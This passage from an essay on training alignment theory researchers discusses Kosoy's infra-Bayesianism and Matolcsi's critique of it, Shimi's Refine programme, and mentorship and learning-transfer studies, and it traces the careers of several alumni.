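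Kosoy knew about the problem. Her best answer was that the universe is probably finite, so an agent that builds a hell gives up space it could have used for something good. This did not reassure Matolcsi, who argued that an agent that had already created most ordinary pleasures might next want the experience of rescuing somebody from a torture chamber, and would need to have one. Kosoy granted that her arguments might be completely wrong. But she thought that when people understand a question this poorly, they usually learn more from working out the mathematics than from debating the philosophy.

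She also guessed that real systems would be close enough to the ideal for the theory to offer useful insights. In a discussion under the review, she gave an example of a kind of result Matolcsi had found scarce. A standard learning agent can fail to reach the best possible reward in repeated games against something that predicts its choices. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it, as long as the reward never depends on what the agent would do in situations that cannot occur. She added that this describes what an agent should achieve and is not yet a concrete algorithm.

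Matolcsi's case is a counterexample to the strongest claim about early mentorship, that a first framework always fixes how a person sees the problem. He rejected the agenda's starting point as well as some of its results. He also came to prefer an AI with fairly short-term, local goals over one that maximises human values as it understands them. The AI he preferred would report a surprising discovery to people before acting on it. Kosoy seems to have made it easy for him to disagree. She answered his questions for three months, and MATS later linked his review just below her account of the agenda.

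Matolcsi is only one dissenter, so his case doesn't show how common such independence is. He arrived with years of mathematical training from elsewhere, and people who are comfortable in a framework have little reason to publish a review of it. His months of study were not necessarily wasted. In April 2023 he published an argument that even ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the monotonicity principle, given one fairly natural assumption. He could hardly have found that argument without learning the theory.

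The dissenter largely agreed with Shimi, however, about how to train newcomers. He advised them to pick a problem and try to build their own theory before reading Kosoy's in any depth. He expected that most would get stuck but would then understand her choices better, and that a few might find a framework that made progress easier. He regretted not having spent even a few weeks on this himself. He thought people interested in agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world could spend less time on their own theory first, because infra-Bayesianism might have insights there.

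Matolcsi also gave the debate's best concrete example of a framework constraining someone's thinking. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is partly an attempt to say what makes one theory of the world simpler than another. Kosoy was already thinking in infra-Bayesian terms when she took up that question, so she built her answer inside the framework. Matolcsi saw no strong reason why the answer had to be infra-Bayesian, and thought the monotonicity principle came mainly from the infra-Bayesian parts. If he was right, using the framework introduced a flaw into her theory. But Kosoy had invented the framework herself, so its influence on her didn't come from a mentor. People can also repair such flaws while working within the framework, as in Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, posted in April 2025.

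A difficult framework can narrow a trainee's view, whatever they end up believing, because a trainee who spends a whole programme on notation has no time to compare approaches. After three months, Matolcsi did not claim to understand infra-Bayesianism in detail, and he reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the original series of posts. In March 2023 even Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of the theory in the language of game theory. It has probably become quicker to learn since. Kosoy and Appel now tell readers of their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to start with Gelb's newer account, because the original uses obsolete notation and they had not written it with teaching in mind.

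### Scientists who leave their mentor's subject

Established sciences have trained enough people for mentorship to be studied statistically. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors attract good students, which makes it hard to tell what the mentoring contributed. Ma and colleagues therefore grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, such as citations, number of students and rank of university. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who had graduated before their mentor won had about 2.1 times the odds of winning a prize themselves, and 1.4 times the odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences, compared with students of the other mentors in the group.

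Protégés also did better if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few papers with them. Ma and colleagues write that if a protégé wrote every paper with the mentor, their odds of winning a prize would be about 22% of those of a protégé who wrote none with the mentor, but the coefficient in their results table implies about 6%. Raising the share of joint papers by ten percentage points would lower the odds by 14% on the first figure and 24% on the second. Each unit on their index of topic difference multiplied the odds by about six, though a unit on that index has no everyday meaning.

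The matching supports the comparison between mentors, but not the comparison between protégés who left a mentor's topic and those who stayed, because abler or more confident scientists may be more likely to leave and might have done well anyway. Everyone in the study served an apprenticeship, so the finding supports leaving a mentor's subject at some point but does not show whether a newcomer should skip the apprenticeship. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, in *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), that students who become small copies of a good mentor still do well, but those who apply what they learned to a topic of their own do better.

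Ma and colleagues suggest that the protégés learned *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. In science, it includes how to choose problems and frame research questions. The researchers did not measure it, but if they are right, a successful protégé can leave the mentor's topic and keep part of the mentor's way of posing problems. A change of topic is therefore poor evidence that someone has escaped a framework. Shimi worried about this inheritance, but here it may be what helps people most.

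The study also gives reason to be cautious about judging alignment researchers early in their careers. For about ten years after graduation, students whose mentors never won a prize were ahead, averaging 37 citations a year against 28 for the other students, but after that the order reversed. Uzzi's explanation is that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while people take longer to see the value of more controversial ideas. Even the earliest MATS alumni are only halfway to the ten-year mark.

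Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied researchers in the life sciences, mostly neuroscience, who had a doctoral mentor and then a postdoctoral mentor. They collected 18,856 sets of a trainee and two mentors, and had enough data on 2,109 of them for their final model. They measured how similar two researchers were by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out joint papers. They counted trainees as having continued in academia if they later trained at least one other person, which about 60% never did.

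Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors had worked on dissimilar things, and also if their own early work was close to their mentors', especially the postdoctoral mentor's. Liénard and colleagues conclude that it helps to combine two distant bodies of expertise, which requires learning both. But dissimilarity between mentors improved the model's fit only about a fifth as much as the number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained. Each additional trainee per decade on that mentor's record was associated with 8.9% higher odds of continuing.

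Closeness to a mentor helped in one study and distance helped in the other, but the studies covered different periods and outcomes. Liénard and colleagues looked at work from before the end of training and asked who went on to train others, while Ma and colleagues looked at whole careers and asked who won the highest honours. Resembling a mentor may help someone get established, and leaving the mentor's subject may help later. SERI hoped its scholars would follow the same order.

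The evidence closest to alignment theory comes from mathematics. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) analysed 95,502 people, mainly mathematicians, who earned doctorates between 1945 and 2000. They measured success by how many doctoral students each person later supervised. Each additional supervisor a person had lowered the odds of never supervising anyone by about 28%, and raised the expected number of students by about 29% among those in a position to have any.

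For the 9,296 people with exactly two supervisors, Wuestman and colleagues measured the distance between the supervisors in the academic family tree, from 0 if one had taught the other to 1 if they had no known ancestor in common. Going from 0 to 1 raised the expected number of students by 7%, but also raised the odds of having none by 14%. Two supervisors who had studied under the same person score one half, so replacing them with an unrelated pair would raise the expected number by only about 4% and the odds of having none by about 7%. The pattern resembles Shimi's bet, in which unusual combinations fail more often but occasionally succeed. However, Liénard and colleagues found that distance in the family tree was only weakly related to how much two mentors' work differed, and did not help them predict who would continue.

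### Why a small field may differ

A chemist who leaves a supervisor's topic can usually join another that has journals, jobs and experienced people, and will keep the basic concepts of chemistry, which nearly all the alternatives share. In alignment theory, a mentor's agenda often supplies the basic concepts as well as the topic. A trainee who gives up Kosoy's idealised agents, as Matolcsi did, may have to leave behind most of what they learned and either find one of the very few other mentors or work alone. Leaving is therefore harder in alignment than in the fields these researchers studied, and a bigger intellectual change.

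Alignment theory also differs in who judges success. Ma and colleagues could count prizes and academy elections, which don't depend on the mentor's opinion alone, but in alignment theory the mentors are often the only people able to assess a newcomer's work. Ma and colleagues also cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly named as their most successful protégés people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. If mentors in alignment theory have the same bias, a trainee who stays close to the mentor's work will look better than one who moves away from it.

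Shorter training could make a first framework either less or more limiting. Doctoral students and postdocs spend years with a mentor, whereas MATS scholars spend a few months. A few months may be too little time to make anyone's thinking rigid, or just enough to acquire the crude copy that Kulveit described without learning the original's limits.

The career studies also measure what happens to individuals, while Shimi was mainly concerned with the range of ideas in the field. The field stays varied if each student absorbs a different mentor's assumptions, but with only a few mentors it could become narrower even if every student does well. In the summer of 2022, Wentworth was training more than a third of the MATS cohort. GeneSmith, a reader of his post, warned that an error in the conventional wisdom would become harder to find if the most talented newcomers all competed for the same fast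 track. Wentworth referred GeneSmith to his answer to Neal, that he gave trainees little direct feedback, and GeneSmith was satisfied. That answer describes how one mentor behaves, but doesn't address what happens when a few mentors train most of the newcomers.

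## Whether research skill can be taught apart from a subject

Shimi's plan for Refine assumed that research skill is at least partly separate from the subject people learn it in. Psychologists have studied a similar question for decades, often with mathematics students.

### Refine's result

Shimi reviewed the programme a few weeks after it ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). It was meant to produce people with their own radically different agendas, like Kosoy and Wentworth. He judged that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working out a direction, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

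Shimi was happy with much else about Refine. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. Several established researchers told him that participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end. He adds in a footnote to *What I Learned Running Refine* that some participants had already been working on alignment and that other researchers gave negative feedback. In the exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

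People often praise courses that taught them little. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for Ph.D. students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) found no measurable benefit from short courses for new doctoral students in the life sciences. It contrasts this result with earlier studies that called such courses effective because participants were satisfied and thought them valuable.

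Karen Word works with The Carpentries, which runs two-day workshops in programming and data skills. In *When Do Workshops Work?* (2017), she praised Feldon and colleagues for grading students' papers repeatedly over two years instead of using surveys. But she pointed out that only 48 of the 294 students had taken a short course, and that the courses probably had different aims. If some taught writing well and others taught statistics well, averaging across the courses could hide both benefits. The other students could also have learned much of the same material later in their doctorates. Alignment trainees often have no later course where they can catch up, so a useful programme might make a more lasting difference to them.

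Word's evidence for her own workshops is mostly self-reported. For example, 77% of respondents to a long-term survey felt more confident with the tools they had learned. She agrees that people learn more when the same teaching is spread over weeks, and defends short courses mainly for cases where teachers or time are scarce. Alignment is such a case because it has few mentors.

### How little five people can show

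Suppose each of the five participants in a programme like Refine independently has a 45% chance of starting a radically new agenda. The probability that all five fail is then 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. Even a programme that worked for nearly half its participants would therefore produce Refine's result about one time in twenty.

| True chance of success for each person | Probability that none of five succeeds |
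|---|---|
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

Hardly anyone would have expected a success rate of 45%, and the result does little to distinguish between more realistic rates, since it is only a bit more than twice as likely if the true rate is 5% as if it is 20%. By the same one-in-twenty standard, a programme with 30 participants and no successes would have ruled out rates above about 10%. Even a 10% success rate might be worth funding in a field with so few agendas.

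Shimi also judged the participants very early. Wentworth spent about five years on problems related to agency before he turned to alignment, so a Refine participant who was going to start a new agenda might well have had no visible results by November 2022. Shimi's standard was also high. SERI hoped that its scholars would eventually develop independent directions, and two of the five participants had already met that lower standard.

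### Shimi's explanations and his change of mind

Shimi thought Refine had failed because he had not pursued its goal hard enough. He had advertised mainly on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where many alignment researchers first hear of the problem. The applicants were alike in many ways as a result, and there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist among them.

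His second explanation was selection. To work independently straight after a programme, someone must want to start on conceptual alignment at once and be able to bear the emotional and financial strain. They also have to generate their own ideas, make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve in at least one.

The third explanation concerned how Refine was taught. The programme had consisted mostly of discussions of Shimi's two main concepts and feedback on participants' ideas. He now thought participants should have begun with structured exercises, an early effort to find as many flaws as possible in accounts of alignment, and a quick tour of existing research. They would then have needed less help connecting their ideas to alignment, and his feedback would have been far more useful. Before the programme, Shimi had argued that newcomers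 don't need to know all the earlier literature. A quick tour covers much less than that, but he had come to think that people need more knowledge of the subject before general criticism can help them.

Only this last explanation is about what people can learn. If Refine's result was mainly due to the applicant pool and the selection, it is weak evidence about whether a generalist can teach research skill. With five participants and no comparison group, nobody can tell which explanation matters most.

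Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers and new agendas, because it leaves the hardest questions, such as what anyone would have to do to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could be reasonable if there was plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But his epistemology team at Conjecture was working on those questions, and he believed nearly every other organiser he knew was better at running programmes, so he planned no second cohort.

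He stopped partly because he thought he could make better use of his time, so his decision is weak evidence against generalist mentors. Other programmes had also grown since he conceived of Refine, when people outside America had nothing comparable to join in person. In the comments, he said that he had shared his ideas with the MATS organisers, including productive mistakes and a reading list on the history of science. The main gap he expected MATS to leave was recruiting people with very different backgrounds, which he thought PIBBSS might manage.

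His doubt about delegating the hard questions applies to any programme that trains people for later work, but less to an apprenticeship like Kosoy's, where a trainee contributes to the mentor's research during the programme.

### Newcomers' first ideas

Shimi blamed his advertising for the lack of variety, but a wider pool might not have helped much if newcomers tend to have the same ideas. Wentworth raised this possibility in September 2022 in reply to people who wanted to fund nearly everyone who applied to work on alignment. They compared alignment to venture capital, where investors back many start-ups because they can't tell which will succeed. This works best when the bets are independent, but Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI.

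If a hundred newcomers each have an idea with a 1% chance of working, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. If 75 of the newcomers share the same idea, there are only 26 independent ideas, and the chance falls to about 23%.

In Wentworth's experience, newcomers from other backgrounds also repeat each other's ideas. Those who know less about the standard arguments suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems until none are left. Those drawn to theory often reinvent methods for an AI to infer what people want from what they do. Wentworth himself started with an idea of this kind.

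If Hubinger is right that each version of training an AI to help is a whole research topic, the 75 people in the example need not succeed or fail together. One person might train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans, while another person trains an AI to interpret a network's internal workings. The number of separate bets would then be well above 26. But Hubinger also said these suggestions are not yet ideas for how to solve alignment, so a newcomer would still need to find something specific to try. Nicholas Kross, a reader who had practised predicting Wentworth's objections with someone at a conference, came to a similar view of his own early ideas.

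Experienced researchers may also think alike. A reader called foodforthought, who described themselves as a fairly senior researcher from another discipline, argued that insiders in a young field share concepts, tools and tastes, so they explore only a small part of the possible ideas. They suggested pairing outsiders with experts, much as PIBBSS does, and disclosed that they were looking for such an opening themselves.

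Wentworth estimated that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. He thought his summer training had saved the median participant about three of those years. His own earlier research on related problems had saved him three or four years but had taken about five, so he did not recommend it as a shortcut. He had noticed that philosophers tend to progress unusually fast, and he expected people who had worked at several start-ups to do better than people who had worked at only one large company.

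All these figures are one mentor's impressions, which he labelled subjective and tentative. He had trained about a dozen people that summer and had no comparison group. He judged their progress by how good their project ideas seemed to him, but they had spent two days learning to predict his objections, so their ideas would probably have looked better to him even if they were no more likely to work. Elsewhere he suggested a less personal measure, how often trainees switch projects, because people who learn something important about the problem tend to change what they work on. Most of his participants switched several times, although he warned that the measure would become unreliable if people aimed for it.

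Wentworth expected slower progress from people who focus on the technical details of one approach and seldom argue with anyone who sees the problem differently. He guessed that this slowed researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, more than those at Conjecture or DeepMind, where he believed views were more varied. The same would presumably apply to Kosoy's trainees. But Hannah Gabor wrote a useful account of infra-Bayesian haggling during a single programme, which suggests that useful work doesn't require Wentworth's five years of preparation, unless one doubts that Kosoy's agenda is useful. Those five years are mainly the time it takes to judge agendas for oneself, since someone who accepts an existing agenda can start contributing to it almost at once.

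### Teaching strategies for mathematics

The mathematician George Pólya thought that people could learn to solve problems in general. In *How to Solve It*, he recommended strategies such as trying a simpler version of a problem first. Schoenfeld (1979) tested whether such advice helps in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*. He recruited seven advanced science and mathematics students at Berkeley and randomly chose four to learn five strategies. Over two weeks, all seven worked on the same 20 practice problems and saw the same solutions. The four also had a list of the strategies and notes showing where each solution used them.

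| | Problems solved before, out of 5 | Problems solved after, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four students who learned the strategies | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 5, 2, 4, 2 |
| Three students who only practised | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

All four students who learned the strategies improved more than any of the other three did. If the strategies made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 35.

One problem in the final test shows how the strategies helped. For positive numbers *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, students had to prove that

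(*p*² + 1)(*q*² + 1)(*r*² + 1)(*s*² + 1) / *pqrs* ≥ 16.

The better approach is to try the problem with one variable. Since (*x* − 1)² is never negative, *x*² + 1 is at least 2*x*, so (*x*² + 1)/*x* is at least 2. Multiplying four such terms gives at least 2⁴, or 16. Three of the four students who had learned the strategies solved the problem. Of the three who had only practised, two got lost in algebra, and the third nearly solved it because she had worked out the strategy from the practice problems on her own.

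She was an exception. Another problem asked how many subsets a set of *n* things has. Trying sets of one, two and three things gives 2, 4 and 8, which suggests that the answer is 2ⁿ. All four students who had learned this strategy solved the problem, and none of the others tried small cases. The others had not simply forgotten the practice problems, because they could still quote some of them almost word for word after the experiment.

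However, students who knew a strategy did not always use it. One student had the list in front of her and still spent the first five minutes on messy algebra. She changed course only when a recorded message told her to stop and look over her work. Both groups heard this message every five minutes, but only students with the list also heard a reminder to consult it, which may explain some of their advantage. Two of the five strategies showed no clear benefit. One was breaking a problem into smaller goals, which Schoenfeld later recognised as a family of skills that he could not teach with a few examples.

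Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010) argue the opposite in *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*. They write that in the half-century since Pólya's book, nobody had produced a body of randomised experiments showing that lessons in general strategies improve problem solving. Schoenfeld's experiment was randomised, but one experiment on seven people does not amount to such a body of evidence.

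Sweller and colleagues' main positive evidence comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Masters got about 70% right and weekend players about 30%. When later researchers used random positions, both groups managed only about 30%. The masters had done better on real positions because they had learned tens of thousands of them, and the best moves in each, over a decade or more, not because they had better memories in general. Sweller and colleagues conclude that skill in mathematics also consists of a large store of knowledge about particular kinds of problem. They recommend that beginners study worked examples, which are problems with every step of the solution written out. Many randomised experiments show that beginners learn more this way than by solving the equivalent problems themselves.

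Schoenfeld called their argument a straw man in a reply quoted in *Latest Doceamus against inquiry-based learning* (Hake, 2010). In his view, mathematical problem-solving has its own techniques that students can learn, so technique and knowledge don't compete. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Schoenfeld's students already knew a good deal of mathematics and his strategies helped them use it. Neither his experiment nor the chess studies suggest that a strategy can replace missing knowledge.

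Teaching the content well doesn't guarantee flexible skill either. Some lessons aim to give pupils *schemas*, general patterns they can recognise in new problems. In *Teaching for near Transfer*, Jerrim and colleagues (2025) looked at 280,000 primary pupils who took an international test in 2019. They found no evidence that pupils whose mathematics teachers used this approach were better at problems outside their national curriculum. The study didn't assign pupils to teachers at random, so other differences between classes could have hidden a benefit.

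### Transfer from one subject to another

Psychologists call the use of a skill outside the setting where someone learned it *transfer*. It is *near* if the settings are closely related, such as algebra and geometry, and *far* if they are not, such as algebra and Chinese. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 people who had trained with memory tasks, video games, music, chess or games that involve exercise. People improved at tasks close to the ones they had practised. On distant tasks, they outperformed the comparison groups by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile. This small benefit disappeared after Gobet and Sala corrected for unpublished results and kept only studies whose comparison group also did an engaging activity.

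Computer programming seems to be an exception. Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive benefits of learning computer programming*, combined 105 studies and found an average far-transfer effect of 0.47 standard deviations, with benefits for creative thinking, mathematics and awareness of one's own thinking. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between the two reviews comes from the skills and how much from the comparison groups, which accounted for all the difference in Gobet and Sala's figures. But programming involves breaking a task into steps and finding one's own errors, as does mathematics.

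A reading programme for young children shows more clearly how shared parts can produce transfer. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools to follow the programme either for three years or for only the last of those years. Children with the full programme did better in both reading and mathematics 14 months after it ended. Better reading accounted for about half of the gain in mathematics. This makes sense because the mathematics test was mostly word problems, and better readers could understand more of the questions.

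When tasks share fewer parts, skill may hardly carry over at all. In *No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks*, Gabriel and Mushtaq (2026) had people solve puzzles by applying rules to turn one string of symbols into another. Over four days, each participant practised 72 puzzles with one set of five rules. On the first and last days, they also tried puzzles with a different set of rules. If practice had given them a general sense of which moves bring a string closer to its goal, they should have improved on both kinds. The 56 people in the analysis got better at the puzzles they practised, but their gains on the others were no larger than attempting the few test puzzles could explain.

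No one taught a method to these participants or to the students in Schoenfeld's comparison group. Both groups practised by solving many problems of one kind, and they mostly failed to learn a method they could use more widely. Schoenfeld's other students did learn strategies they could use elsewhere, at least on similar problems, because he named the strategies and showed them where each applied.

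### What the research predicts for alignment training

None of these experiments involved alignment researchers, and all of them used problems whose answers the experimenter already knew. They show more about how people learn to solve problems than about how they learn to choose them, and choosing a problem was the harder part of what Shimi asked his participants to do.

They still give reason to expect little from teaching the history and philosophy of science by itself. In its first week, Refine asked participants to apply lessons from chemistry or astronomy to AI, which is far transfer. The ten weeks of criticism that followed gave them practice on alignment itself. This training would probably leave participants with a better grasp of alignment but no special ability to invent frameworks. Shimi's review fits that expectation, but it fits his own explanations equally well.

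PIBBSS should work best when the new problem requires some of the skills used in a fellow's own discipline, as word problems require reading. The first cohort's experience with decision theory and evolutionary biology fits this.

Wentworth's exercises resemble what worked for Schoenfeld. He names each skill, and trainees practise it on technical material with a partner who interrupts when they drift. The experiment suggests that such exercises help people who already know the relevant mathematics, and Rohan did struggle most where he lacked background knowledge. It also suggests that skills with an obvious cue will be easier to pick up. Theorists can learn to ask for an example whenever they notice a vague sentence, but they have no such cue for when an intuition is ready to become a conjecture. The bigger risk is that trainees will fail to use the skills after the programme, when they have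 no partner to interrupt them. Some of Schoenfeld's students forgot a strategy within minutes of needing it, even with the list in front of them.

Sweller and colleagues would expect Kosoy's method to produce skilled work fastest, because her trainees spend their time on the definitions and proofs of one theory. But their evidence on worked examples comes from beginners, and Kosoy's trainees are already research mathematicians. The puzzle experiment suggests that much of what her trainees learn may not transfer to work outside infra-Bayesianism.

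SERI hoped that scholars would become independent later, which depends on some of their research skill carrying over to new work. Students may pick up a mentor's tacit knowledge over several years, but Schoenfeld's comparison group saw 20 good solutions in two weeks and mostly missed the strategies behind them. In a programme of ten or twelve weeks, a mentor would do better to explain why they chose a problem, tried a simpler case or gave up on a proof.

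## What became of the people trained, and what kept them working

People who trained in 2022 have had about four years to build a career in theory or leave it. Staff pages, alumni pages and their own posts show where several of them went.

### Refine's five participants

In Conjecture's review of Refine, Adam Shimi predicted that most, and perhaps all, of the five participants would make relevant contributions to the field. One of them, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, has done so mainly by organising other people's research. He is executive director of Iliad, which started in May 2025 and had 15 to 20 full-time staff by August 2026. His list of posts, *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel*, includes a 2024 announcement of a conference on theoretical alignment and a job advertisement for Timaeus, a research group. In 2026 he posted about a planned alignment journal, Iliad's course and several rounds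 of fellowships.

The Intensive course grew from about 15 students in June 2026 to about 37 in August, and applications per cohort rose tenfold between April and September. About 15 specialists wrote the curriculum, and Iliad credits the network that Gietelink Oldenziel had built over the years for bringing them together. In the first edition, the staff finished almost every module within two days of teaching it.

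Shimi listed a larger network among every participant's gains from Refine, though it is not known how much of Gietelink Oldenziel's network came from those three months. Shimi wanted Refine to produce people with new agendas. Gietelink Oldenziel instead runs an organisation that hopes to support other people's new agendas, so he may still add to the variety Shimi wanted.

Linda Linsefors was also helping newcomers in 2026, as a mentor at AFFINE's seminar. Paul Bricman had turned to a more practical problem, how to evaluate AI systems while keeping parts of the test private. In comments collected in *Paul Bricman*, he discusses attackers who try to recover hidden text by guessing it. The defence is to store only a *hash* of the text, a scrambled version that can be used to check a guess but is hard to reverse. Bricman's hash is deliberately slow to compute, so someone with a single processor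 core would need a couple of years to try a million guesses, at about a minute each. This is useful safety work, but very different from his proposal at Refine to tie an AI's internal representations to human ones.

### Kosoy's scholars

David Matolcsi criticised infra-Bayesianism at the end of his time in Vanessa Kosoy's MATS group. He then spent a little over a year as a researcher on another theoretical agenda, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why he became sceptical of that one too. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its work, and MATS once similarly directed Kosoy's applicants to his earlier review.

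Matolcsi has twice learned a difficult agenda well enough to criticise it as an insider, and both times the people whose work he criticised thought the criticism worth sharing. Learning from Kosoy did not tie him to her framework. But he was a trained mathematician before he met her, so his success at ARC may owe more to his earlier training than to MATS.

Gergely Szucs stayed closer to Kosoy. Two years after his MATS research sprint, he was at ALTER, where Kosoy directs AI research, and was teaching the mathematics that leads up to infra-Bayesianism. Gergely and Kōshin's *Announcement* describes a six-week course, at four hours a week, for people with the skills of a university mathematics student, though no degree was required. Gergely and Kōshin later reported a very promising number of applications.

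Other scholars' careers are harder to trace. Hannah Gabor's account of infra-Bayesian haggling appeared in May 2024, and her present work is unknown. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) also came out of MATS. It starts from Kosoy's sketch of how a system of logic could get its meaning from infra-Bayesian beliefs. The sketch had known faults, such as maps that should have been continuous but weren't. The article tests several kinds of mathematical structure that might repair them and reports that none works. A negative result like this saves later researchers some time, but it helps a young researcher get a job less than a theorem would.

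Most people who wrote about infra-Bayesianism seem to have worked on it only briefly, judging by LessWrong's list of posts on the theory. Apart from Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel, nobody named on the list posted research for more than a year. Brittany Gelb was the most productive newcomer, with nine posts between May and December 2025, four of them of proofs. The list gives no names for jointly written posts and may miss papers published elsewhere, so it probably leaves out some people who stayed.

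### Thomas Larsen's route out of theory

Thomas Larsen studied infra-Bayesianism alone before he had a mentor. In May 2022 he published a long explanation of how the theory handles decisions when the true world is missing from an agent's hypotheses. That summer he joined John Wentworth's MATS group, and he later returned to work with Nate Soares of MIRI.

In a testimonial that Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni* reproduces from the programme's own site, Larsen says he learned more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have otherwise. Without it, he says, he would have kept "independently learning infra-bayesianism because I liked math", with no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. After MATS, he felt able to focus on what he thought was most important and what confused him most. Matolcsi's reason for choosing Kosoy's group was nearly the same as Larsen's for studying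 infra-bayesianism.

According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, Larsen first continued his theoretical MATS work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety laws. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and MATS credits him as a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*.

Larsen counts as a loss if the goal is lasting theoretical research. But he credits MATS with teaching him to judge for himself what matters, which Wentworth and Shimi both wanted newcomers to learn. Someone who can make that judgement may conclude, as MIRI did, that theory is not the best use of the next few years. A programme that teaches people to choose their own direction should therefore expect some of them to choose a different field. People apprenticed in one agenda face that choice less often, because their mentor has already chosen the direction.

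| Person | Training | Latest known work | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Refine | Directs Iliad, 2026 | Field-building, for theory |
| Linda Linsefors | Refine | Mentored at AFFINE's seminar, 2026 | Field-building |
| Paul Bricman | Refine | Private evaluation of AI systems | Other alignment work; present job unknown |
| Chin Ze Shen | Refine | – | Unknown |
| Tamsin Leake | Refine | – | Unknown |
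| David Matolcsi | Kosoy's MATS group | Researcher at ARC, since left | Theory; present job unknown |
| Gergely Szucs | MATS sprint, then a project from Kosoy | Taught learning theory at ALTER, early 2025 | Theory; present job unknown |
| Hannah Gabor | MATS, on an idea of Kosoy's | Article on haggling, 2024 | Unknown |
| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth's summer group | AI Futures Project | Elsewhere: forecasting, after policy |
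| Rohan | Wentworth's autumn group | – | Unknown |

"Unknown" in the table means that information is missing, not that the person has left the field. Wentworth trained about a dozen people in the summer of 2022 alone, and Larsen may not be typical of them.

The two people with theoretical posts after their training both worked on Kosoy's agenda first. This may favour apprenticeship, but there are only two cases, and half the table is incomplete. Neither case shows that the person was still doing theory in late 2026.

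### What the alumni surveys can show

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, or 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, that is 78%, or about 56 people.

If the 72 respondents were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni. The true share working on alignment could then be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others did, to about 90%, if all of them did. People who stayed in the field were probably more likely to answer, so the true share is likely below 78%, but the survey can't show by how much.

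Like MATS's later figure of 75%, this figure combines theorists with everyone else, though some people's descriptions of their work hint at who was doing theory. One alumnus was doing what they called "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI. Another was trying to break neural networks down into their parts, so that better interpretability could lead to research on agent foundations and then on alignment. A simple count would class this person as a non-theorist, even though the interpretability work was meant to lead to theory.

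MATS noticed that many of those who planned to stay in research were interested in interpretability, and that many alumni were considering academia, government or policy. Larsen's route was therefore not unusual.

Publications are a poor measure of careers, because a scholar who publishes a mentor's idea and then leaves the field counts the same as one who starts a long line of work. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. Most thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme.

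A later survey is even less useful. MATS sent it out in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. According to an unsigned analysis of the replies, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. In its table, the most common benefit alumni named was better research or technical skills, with 32 people, against 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for professional connections. Yet its written conclusion is that alumni named connections and a stronger CV more often than skills. The counts are too close to show clearly whether skills or contacts matter more.

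PIBBSS's count of first-year fellows who made interesting progress was based on their projects at the end of one summer, so it doesn't show who stayed in the field. At least one later fellow, Mateusz Bagiński, moved into field-building when he led AFFINE's seminar.

### Selection before training

A programme can have successful alumni simply because it admitted people who would have succeeded anyway. Kosoy's entry requirements make this especially likely. If someone could already prove theorems when they were admitted and is still proving them three years later, the training may have changed the subject of their theorems without making them better at proving them.

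Her requirements also leave a small pool of candidates, since she mostly expects doctoral students and postdocs. Only 20% of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey had a doctorate, and another 40% had a master's degree.

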